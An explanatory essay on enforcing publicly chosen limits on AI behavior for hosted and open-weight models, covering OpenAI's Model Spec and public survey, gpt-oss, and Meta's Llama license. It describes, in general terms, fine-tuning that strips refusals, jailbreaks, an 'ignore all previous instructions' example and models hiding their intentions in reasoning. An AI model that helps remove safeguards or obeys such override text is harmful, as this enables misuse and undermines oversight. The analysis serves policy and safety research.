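# Open-weight AI models and whether publicly chosen limits on AI behavior can be enforced

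## What a collectively set bound is, and what releasing the weights changes

Some AI developers and governments want the public to help decide what AI systems may never do. OpenAI made an early proposal of this kind in a post titled *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (16 February 2023). It wanted to let each user adjust its chatbot, ChatGPT, to their own values, though only "up to limits defined by society", and it thought many decisions about those limits should be made collectively. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers. Other AI systems are files that anyone may download and retrain to remove the limits. A public decision about what AI may do might therefore bind some systems and not others.

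OpenAI wanted limits because unlimited customization could help people misuse the technology and could produce flattering systems that only strengthen their users' existing beliefs. It wanted outsiders to help set the limits because its charter committed it to avoiding "undue concentration of power", and it thought deciding everything itself would break that commitment.

The proposal separates defaults from bounds. A default is how a model behaves unless a user or developer asks for something else. A bound is a limit that its makers intend no user to be able to switch off. OpenAI still uses this distinction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public rulebook for model behavior, distinguishes a small set of "hard rules", which neither users nor outside developers can override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. For example, ChatGPT should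 generally write a mocking "roast" of a user who asks for one, since the policy against abuse is only a default, but it should not help anyone make a bomb, however they phrase the request.

Collective choice covers any decision by or for a public, whether made through a survey, a deliberative panel, a vote or a legislature. These decisions differ greatly in how binding they are. In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in what it called a democratic process, in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides by a transparent procedure. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, and one suggested topic was which categories of content the makers of AI models should limit or refuse. In the announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it did not at the time intend the results to bind its decisions,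 and that it saw the program as a complement to government regulation. A statute, by contrast, is a collective choice that courts can enforce. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that users personalize a model within bounds set by organizations and by national or supranational authorities.

OpenAI's grant program assumed that users reach the model through a company. It limited the grants to questions about model behavior because it could then test the answers by comparing a model adjusted to fit the public's recommendation with an unadjusted one. That comparison is easy for a company that controls which version its users get.

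### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a very large file of numbers. In pre-training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further, usually on far less data, to change how it behaves. At OpenAI in 2023, human reviewers rated sample answers according to written guidelines, and the model generalized from those ratings to requests nobody had foreseen. OpenAI compared this process to training a dog. A limit such as refusing to help with bombs is encoded somewhere in the numbers rather than written in the file as an explicit rule.

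Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the model and change it. OpenAI released two models for download in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has about 117 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file and runs on a single graphics chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one is 12.8 GiB and runs on machines with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of chip time, but copying it only requires downloading the file.

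A hosted model stays on a company's servers, and people reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. It need not be fully open source, since the developer may keep the training data and code private or attach conditions to use. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a range of access, from models that outsiders cannot use, through chatbots and APIs, to the unrestricted release of weights, data and code. Some companies even let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API. For a bound, however, the dividing line is whether the weights can be downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the line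 at the same point, because a release cannot be undone after that and what the developer does beforehand matters more.

The company that releases an open-weight model may also host it in an app, and other firms may host it on their own servers. A bound can therefore hold for people who use the app but fail for those who run the model on their own computers.

Open release also has benefits to weigh against any loss of control. People can run a model privately, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and examine it without the developer's permission. Bengio and colleagues note that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a published model may be the only kind that poorer groups can build on. OpenAI wanted public input to avoid concentrating power. Releasing the weights also serves that aim, but it removes the central control that a host would use to carry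 out the public's decision.

### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its computers, so it can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, check who its customers are, and suspend the accounts of people who break its rules. It can also change the model or withdraw it. There is little dispute that releasing the weights gives up these controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses a version of this list to argue against releasing the weights of the most capable models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the same losses, although it aims to make open release safer and values the research it allows.

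Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer enforce the use of filters, because they are separate programs. A publisher can release a filter alongside the weights, but users can run the model without it. The developer also cannot monitor use directly, because the model runs on other people's machines, or suspend accounts, because there are none. Developers can still learn something about use indirectly by studying abuse of comparable hosted models, tracking modified versions that people post in public, or embedding a hidden signal in the model before release so that they can later recognize its output or models derived from it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reviews these methods and finds that the indirect ones do not fully make up for the loss of direct monitoring, and that hidden signals are harder to preserve in a downloadable model than in a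 hosted one.

The largest loss is perhaps the power to update or withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, by Casper and colleagues' count, people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A publisher can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Hugging Face and similar sites can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but removal doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

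Anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model, combine it with others, compress it to run on cheaper machines, connect it to tools so that it acts on its own, and pass the result on. They can do all of this without the developer's permission or knowledge.

### Where a bound can sit

Suppose a citizens' panel decides that no AI system may give instructions for making a nerve agent. Somebody then has to implement the decision, which they can do in the model's weights, in the software around the model, in a contract, or in law. Each of these four depends on the cooperation of different people.

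The developer can put the bound in the weights through refusal training, which makes the model decline such requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, or through data filtering, which keeps the dangerous chemistry out of the training material so that the model never learns it well. Only the developer has to cooperate at the start, and every copy then includes the bound. After release, the bound lasts only until someone with a copy undoes it, and people have undone many such limits. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make doing so burdensome. The effort required is called the model's tamper resistance.

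A bound in the surrounding software, such as a filter or an identity check, works only if whoever runs the model cooperates. That is one company for a purely hosted model, but for an open-weight model it is everyone who runs a copy, from a large cloud provider to a student with a laptop. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it acknowledged that businesses wanting the protections built into its own products would in some cases have to add safeguards themselves.

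Contracts take the form of a license or a usage policy, under which users promise not to do certain things. They depend on users keeping that promise, and on the developer being able to detect a breach and willing to act on it. A host can easily enforce the contract by closing an account, but a publisher of weights has to identify a user whose activity it cannot see, and then perhaps take them to court.

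Only a legal bound can apply without the agreement of either the developer or the user. It still needs officials who will enforce it and someone within their reach to enforce it against. A legislature can apply it to the developer, the host, the download site or the user. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is still unclear which of them should be responsible for harm caused by a modified open-weight model.

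Law can also work through the other places, for instance by ordering developers to build a bound into their models. Lessig (1999), in *The Limits in Open Code*, argued that governments can regulate people by regulating the software they use, but that this power shrinks when no company controls the software. In one of the essay's examples, the French government wanted the browser maker Netscape to change SSL, a standard for encrypting web traffic, so that the state could decrypt it. Netscape reportedly replied that there was very little it could do. It had opened its browser's source code, and users who disliked a French version could swap in another. Lessig also noted that hardly anyone wants to drive on the wrong side of the road, because that rule makes driving possible, but plenty of people would like to break the speed limit. A bound on AI is usually more like the speed limit, because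 the people it frustrates have a reason to remove it.

The comparison between open code and weights is imperfect, because Lessig's programmers could read the code, find the part they objected to and replace it, while nobody can read a file of weights that way. But a user can train against a rule without finding it in the weights, so unreadable weights protect a bound only to the extent that retraining is difficult.

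### What it means for a bound to bind

In his later book *Code v2* (2006), Lessig considers two ways to stop the theft of car radios. A legislature could raise the penalty to life in prison, which would leave theft possible but threaten the thief with consequences. Or manufacturers could lock each radio to a single car, so that a stolen one would not work. Lessig adds that social norms and prices also constrain people. For example, American smokers seldom have to think about the police, but they ask before lighting a cigarette in someone else's car.

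A bound on AI can likewise bind in several senses. It may make an act impossible, so that nobody can get the nerve agent instructions out of the model. It may make the act a breach of duty, so that a person who gets them has broken a law or a contract and may be held responsible. Or it may shape what most people do, because the app comes with the limited model and few people will bother to replace it.

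Even on hosted models, safeguards rarely make a behavior strictly impossible, since users sometimes find wordings that get past them. Safeguards can also keep influencing ordinary use after the weights are released. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them, but worry about the few who are highly motivated. How reassuring this is depends on the harm. A bound that most people never bother to remove may prevent a large part of the harm that comes from millions of casual uses, but other people's good behavior doesn't help if one person with a nerve agent is enough to cause a catastrophe.

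The question is in which of these senses a publicly chosen bound extends beyond hosted models to the copies people run themselves. The same bound can apply to those copies in one sense but not another. For example, a criminal law still applies to a person using a downloaded model, even if nothing in the model prevents them from breaking it.

A bound is effective if it can change what people do, and legitimate if it has a right to their obedience or respect. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a widely held view that a state can have effective authority without legitimate authority. Open weights raise the opposite worry, that a bound could be legitimate but have little power to secure obedience.

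## OpenAI in August 2025: public input on behavior and an open-weight release

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models for anyone to download. On August 27 it published the results of asking more than 1,000 people how its models should behave, but it could not enforce its rules for behavior on the gpt-oss models. OpenAI had asked the participants to judge chatbot answers and did not ask them whether it should publish weights.

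OpenAI drew the survey's scenarios from the Model Spec, its public document on model behavior. How much the answers could change a rule depended partly on the rule's place in the Spec's order of authority.

### Whose instructions come first

In the version of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27, root rules have the highest authority. They come only from the Spec and the detailed policies behind it, and no message in a conversation can override them, even one that OpenAI inserts. System rules rank second, and OpenAI can vary them between products or for younger users. Instructions from developers, meaning customers who build on the API, rank third, and instructions from users rank fourth. Guidelines rank last, and a user can override one without mentioning it. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

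Suppose a company builds a math tutor on the API and tells the model to give hints but never the full solution. If a student writes "ignore all previous instructions" and demands the answer, the model should keep giving hints, because the developer's instructions take priority over the user's.

Most root rules are prohibitions. They cover detailed instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, people's private information, copying protected works, and political messages designed to manipulate particular people or groups. The strictest one bans sexual content involving minors, even when a user supplies the text and only wants it translated or edited. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. OpenAI keeps the list fairly short because it expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, used by people who want very different things from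 it.

At the time of the survey, the top level was called "platform". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed it in September 2025 and raised it above the system level, which until then had equal authority.

The Spec covers the models that power OpenAI's products, and it partly describes behavior OpenAI is still working toward. In its 2026 commentary, OpenAI gives several reasons why those models don't fully match the Spec. For example, training can lag behind a change in the text, or a model can learn the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. So even for a hosted model, adding a rule to the Spec doesn't ensure that the model will follow it.

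### What OpenAI asked, and what people answered

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

Participants did not have to read the Spec. Each person saw 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, each with four possible answers. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about the best reply, and GPT-4o had produced the fourth. For each request, participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

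OpenAI chose requests on which reasonable people might differ. In one, a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of the Spec behind the requests. Many concern manner and balance, such as expressing uncertainty, being empathetic and presenting different points of view. Others are closer to limits on behavior, including the sections on erotica and on manipulating political views.

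To compare people's preferences with the Spec, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model and had it rank the same four answers according to the Spec. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

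The 80% figure is hard to interpret. It measures agreement with GPT-5's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the text of the rules. But OpenAI chose contentious requests, so people might agree with the Spec more often on ordinary ones.

OpenAI then had to turn rankings of particular answers into general rules. A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and selected those that brought the ranking closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated process missed. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they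 endorsed the resulting proposals.

### What changed

After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals into the Spec, deferred others, and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority, especially those at the top level. Public input therefore had the least influence over bounds.

One adopted change did affect a limit, the rule on political manipulation. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary of the consultation, gives the wording before and after. The old text allowed general persuasive political content if it did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, politician or party.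 The change clarified the rule without permitting anything the old text had clearly forbidden. The September 2025 update to the Spec included this change and several others based on the survey.

Many participants wanted to go further and let the model write political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused, citing the risk of large-scale, individualized political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but deferred the change pending more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports the same two decisions and notes that OpenAI kept final authority.

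OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling the participants on tailored political messages. Someone comparing four replies to one request can judge whether such a message is a good answer, but not what happens when a campaign sends a million of them. OpenAI makes a similar point about erotica, which participants assessed without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. But this is also a weakness of the survey, which didn't ask participants to consider those tradeoffs.

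On both of these questions, many of the people surveyed wanted looser rules than OpenAI did. The ban on tailored political persuasion is the company's own limit, which it kept after consulting the public even though the answers partly went against it. This complicates the idea that the public sets limits and a few users evade them. Whether such a survey gives a company's rules any authority is a separate question.

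OpenAI returned to the data in January 2026, when Hitzig and colleagues published about 15,000 criteria that participants had written and rated for 986 requests. Some criteria contradict each other. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another was that it should include the relevant Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter version that kept up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request, and they noted that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

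They then tested the criteria on new answers, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When two answers had different scores under the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about three quarters of comparisons, so the criteria predict a group's average preference better than an individual's. The follow-up was a study of preferences and included no new decision about what the models may never do.

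Anthropic had tried a more direct method in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. In their experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals on an online platform called Polis. Anthropic turned the result into a "constitution", a list of written principles, and trained a research model on it. OpenAI's participants, by contrast, ranked answers and left the company to infer the rules. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models, but the experiment did not give the public control over its products.

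The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 applies to its general-access Claude models but not to some models built for specialized uses. Anthropic keeps the weights of the covered models private, so users cannot download and retrain them.

### The gpt-oss release

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that lets people use, modify and redistribute the models, including commercially. In a short usage policy that accompanies the license, OpenAI asks users to comply with applicable law but does not repeat the Spec's list of forbidden behavior.

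The company still trained the models to behave much like its hosted ones. It filtered the pre-training data for harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, reusing a filter it had built for GPT-4o. Afterwards it applied refusal training through a technique called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety policies before it answers. In tests of requests for forbidden content, both models usually came within one or two points of o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model, and they resisted known jailbreaks about as well. (A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals.)

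These results describe the models as OpenAI released them. In the model card, OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals. OpenAI calls the document a model card rather than a "system card" because others would build the systems around the models and make their own safety decisions.

OpenAI told developers that they might need to add safeguards. It said they could fine-tune the models to resist jailbreaks they came across, and that they should filter or summarize the models' written reasoning before showing it to users. OpenAI had deliberately not trained that reasoning to look acceptable, because such training can teach a model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. The reasoning is therefore more useful for monitoring, but it can contain language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies.

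In October 2025 OpenAI released another pair of open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard, which classify content according to a policy the deployer writes. A company running gpt-oss could use them as a filter, but it could also write a much more permissive policy than OpenAI's or use no filter at all.

### How dangerous the model would be without its limits

Before the release, OpenAI wanted to know how much harm a skilled, well-funded attacker could do with the larger model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI further trained versions of it to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared these versions with OpenAI's danger thresholds, its hosted model o3, and open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

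The relevant threshold is called "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields, but it was already treating ChatGPT agent, a hosted product launched in July 2025, as High in biology.

Removing the refusals made a large difference on some tests. One required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, although the knowledge was still in its weights. The altered version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

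The altered model was worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and stayed below expert level even after training aimed at that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lost on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

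The extra training helped very little in cybersecurity. The model scored below o3 on every test, and neither completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

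OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field even after this training. The company also judged that the release might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology, but would not advance it significantly. OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of these two findings. Outside experts reviewed the work and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

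OpenAI did not give the other open models the same extra training, which might have improved them too, so gpt-oss's lead over them is probably smaller than it looks. But OpenAI's estimate of the model's own worst case could be too low, because its training data covered only some of the relevant skills, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology documents that the company had filtered out. Some evidence suggests that this gain would not come easily. The unaltered gpt-oss had seen about half as much biology-related data as o4-mini, yet the two performed similarly on biology tests with refusals removed. This is mildly reassuring about what attackers could add, but it also suggests that this amount of filtering had removed little ability.

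A more serious problem is that the risk of a release is judged by comparison with models that are already public. If each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and argue that developers should also consider absolute risk. They also think that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods.

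When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it assumed that an attacker could remove the model's refusals and asked whether that would matter much for the most severe harms. In biology and cybersecurity, the real safeguard was the model's limited ability, but the other rules in the Spec had no similar safeguard if the refusals were removed.

### One rule, from the Spec to a laptop

The root rule against political manipulation is a good example, because gpt-oss needs no special ability to write a persuasive letter. In one of the Spec's illustrations, a user asks for a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The model should refuse and offer to help with a letter that isn't personally targeted.

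OpenAI controls the rule in the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Survey participants could give their views, and many favored more tailoring, but they had no vote.

OpenAI can enforce the rule at several points in ChatGPT. It trains the model to refuse John's neighbor. It can also watch for requests that get through and act against the account. If a new version misbehaves, OpenAI can withdraw it, as it did with the GPT-4o update. The company can also discourage users without banning them. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* lists warnings and temporary pauses in access, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2026 as part of its measures against child sexual abuse material.

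OpenAI's usage policies prohibit more than the model refuses. They bar individualized campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one before it is sent. A campaign that used the model to write a letter for every John in the city would therefore break the rules, even if it worded the request so that the model complied.

Suppose a political consulting firm builds a canvassing app on the API and tells the model that tailored persuasion is fine. The model should still refuse, since a root rule outranks a developer's instruction. OpenAI can add system messages that the firm never sees, and it can cut off the firm's access. The firm can also enforce the rule by adding its own filter or closing the accounts of people who misuse the app. But the model may have no information about who is using the app, or whether anyone other than the firm is. OpenAI therefore depends largely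 on the firm to influence John's neighbor, and in this case the firm wants the letters written.

The firm could switch to gpt-oss and rent space for it from a cloud company. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages, much as in its hosted models. But only OpenAI can write the system message in its own products. With gpt-oss, the company running the model writes it, and OpenAI no longer has a part in the process. That company can also filter requests, monitor the app and end the contract if it chooses.

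The model might still refuse because of its training, but that can't be counted on. OpenAI's published tests of forbidden content cover categories such as hate, self-harm, sexual material and illicit advice, but not tailored political persuasion. Gpt-oss also followed the order of authority less reliably than o4-mini. In one test, a user tried to make the model print "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time and o4-mini 92%.

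If John's neighbor downloads gpt-oss to a laptop, they take over every role that OpenAI, the consulting firm and the cloud company had. They write the system message, decide whether to use a filter, and can remove the refusals. OpenAI's altered version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open-weight models, so the neighbor might only need to find a modified copy.

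Only a legal authority could now forbid the letter, and only if a law applied. Threats or fraud might be illegal, but tailoring a political message to a voter is ordinary campaign practice in many countries. Where it is lawful, the neighbor also complies with the gpt-oss usage policy. On the laptop, the Spec's root rule is now only a default, though it may still stop people who use the unmodified model and accept its first refusal.

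## Meta's Llama: refusals and a license that travel with the weights

Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion weights, in July 2023, under stricter terms than OpenAI later gave gpt-oss. Meta trained the chat version to refuse harmful requests and required everyone who used any version to agree to a list of forbidden uses. The refusals were in the weights and the forbidden uses were in a contract, so both limits could travel with the file when somebody copied it. Meta chose these rules itself, but a legislature or a citizens' panel could try the same two methods to limit a downloadable model.

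### What refusal training leaves in place

Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Developers train the model to refuse later, by giving it harmful requests and rewarding it for declining. This adjusts the weights until the model is much more likely to refuse such requests than to answer them.

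A model that refuses a request may therefore still have the knowledge to answer it. Refusing is a tendency that someone with the weights can train away.

Training away a model's refusals takes much less work than teaching it a new subject. If a model knows chemistry but refuses to discuss it, training only has to change how it responds to a certain kind of request, whereas a model that has never learned chemistry needs a lot of good text about the subject before it can help anyone. This difference is the main argument for data filtering.

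Meta also published the pretrained version of Llama 2, which had not been trained to refuse requests. It was a worse chatbot, but anyone who wanted a model without refusals could build on it without having to remove refusal training.

### How little it took in 2023

Within months of the release, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM had removed most of the chat version's refusals. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief, describes their work. Ten training examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in Llama-2-Chat and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the hosted model that then powered the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers paid OpenAI less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Someone retraining Llama would have used their own computer or a rented one.

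The altered models then complied with most of the harmful requests in the researchers' tests, including requests for bomb-making instructions and malicious code, which the ten examples had not covered. The researchers concluded that the extra training had broadly removed the safeguards and exposed harmful behavior the models were already capable of, rather than teaching them new harmful behavior. This is what one would expect if refusal is a tendency added on top of knowledge the model already has.

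Both models also became more willing to answer harmful requests after the researchers trained them on popular, harmless datasets of the kind that developers use to improve general abilities, though less so than after the deliberate attack. A hospital that retrains Llama on its own paperwork might therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to or noticing. The brief recommends no particular fix and says that no available fix could guarantee safety.

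These experiments measured whether the models would answer. The harm an answer could do depended on the information the model could provide, and Llama 2 could provide much less than current models can. In 2023, the low cost of removing refusals mattered mostly because later releases would be more capable.

### Attempts to make refusals last

Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. They often measure success in training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Developers of new defenses often report that a model resisted thousands or even tens of thousands of hostile training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same defenses, the best ones last several hundred steps. Defenses that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

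Even a much stronger defense might not deter many people. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether having to collect suitable training data would slow an attacker down much. If it doesn't, a defense could be ten times stronger and still add only a small expense.

In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reviewed methods that go further than refusal training by trying to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Researchers had reversed these too, with fewer than 100 examples. They called protections for open-weight models immature. In the full 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues say major developers have begun to use some of the newer protections in real releases, but it is still hard to test how well these would hold up against real attackers.

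More recent testing has given similar results. The University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and were able to tamper with all of them, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. They found no mention of training the models to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what an attacker could do by retraining the model. Some developers may have done such work without publishing it.

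### How many altered models are in circulation

People who remove a model's refusals often publish the result. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026. The total is 12,360 entries if it includes compressed copies for ordinary computers, blends with other models, and datasets. Llama was the most common Western starting point, accounting for 52% of the entries based on identifiable Western models, or roughly 30% of all entries.

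Until late 2025, people published about 89 new originals a month. In November 2025, new software automated most of the work, and the average rose to about 338 a month over the following months.

Other counts differ, mainly because people count different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number at about 7,000, based on a search for words people use to label these models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 models altered by one removal method, compared with about 600 in 2024. A keyword search picks up repackaged copies and misses altered models whose makers didn't label them. The 10a Labs figure of 3,471 is probably the best estimate of separate acts of removal, although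 it relies on an AI model to sort the search results.

None of these numbers shows how many people use the models, or for what. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but fewer than 8% of the models had more than 10,000, so a few very popular ones raise the average. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, such as those meant for fraud or hacking. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes, and general chatbots were the largest group.

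Other people repackage each original 2.4 times on average, often under different accounts and on different sites, so if one site deletes an entry, several other entries may remain available.

### Hosted models that customers can retrain

The 2023 experiment worked on both Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI never released. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. They concluded that removing safeguards was just as easy and cheap on the closed model, and they advised policymakers to focus less on distinguishing open models from closed ones and more on overseeing how people use both. Gomes (2026) goes further in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, arguing that restricting the release of weights leaves the main problem in place because the weakness affects any model that customers can fine-tune.

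Refusal training is fragile wherever someone can retrain the model. But when a customer buys fine-tuning from a company, the customer sends it the training examples, and the altered model stays on the company's servers. The company can inspect the examples and refuse the job, and it keeps a host's usual controls over the altered model, including the power to withdraw it.

Inspection can miss an attack. The researchers also removed safeguards with examples that were not openly harmful and that moderation tools didn't flag, and Casper and colleagues still list detecting disguised training data as an unsolved problem. But a company that notices the attack later can reverse the result. Meta could not do that with someone else's copy of Llama 2, even if it knew who had altered the model and how.

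### What the license forbids, and whom it binds

Meta's second limit was a license, which did not depend on the model's behavior. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* allows people to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free if they follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Because of conditions like this, Bengio and colleagues don't count Llama as open source, even though anyone can download it.

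Users promise not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for a long list of purposes. Many of these are already crimes or civil wrongs in most countries, such as terrorism, child exploitation, fraud and defamation. The policy also prohibits activities that are often legal, including military uses, work for nuclear industries, espionage, and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery, which it lists as activities that risk death or bodily harm. A weapons company that used the model in lawful work for its own government would break these terms. The policy also forbids users to present the model's output as written by a human.

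A person accepts the Llama 2 license by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the model. Anyone who passes on the model, or one derived from it, must include a copy of the license. Under Meta's terms, someone who gets the file from a friend is bound as soon as they run it, even if they have never visited a Meta website. Meta asks people who download the model from its official Hugging Face page for their contact details, but it has no such record of people who get a copy from a friend.

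The license did not originally protect the refusals. It allowed people to modify Llama 2, and the use policy did not prohibit them from removing its safeguards. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* doesn't prohibit this either. A user could remove the refusals without breaking the terms, as long as they didn't then use the model for a prohibited purpose. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, by contrast, forbids users to intentionally "circumvent or remove" safety measures or to help others do so.

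That clause could also hinder useful work. Researchers have to try stripping a model's safeguards to find out how easily it can be done, and the Llama 4 policy makes no exception for research. Casper and colleagues complain more generally that some major open-weight developers create legal obstacles to good-faith safety testing.

### What Meta can do about a breach

If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the license, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. The agreement sets no fine. All disputes go to California courts, where Meta could presumably seek damages or an injunction.

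Meta first has to learn of the breach. The policy gives an email address for reporting violations, which helps when the misuse is public or an insider is willing to report it. Researchers are also developing ways to tell which model another came from, and Casper and colleagues suggest that these could help developers enforce licenses. Current methods mostly compare two models' weights, so they are of little use when the suspected user keeps the altered model private. Checking all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

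It is also doubtful whether a court would enforce the terms. A contract generally binds only people who have agreed to it, and someone who receives an altered copy without the license may never have seen the terms. Copyright would be stronger because it also applies to people who never agreed to the license. If Meta owned a copyright in the weights, anyone who copied them outside the license terms could be infringing it.

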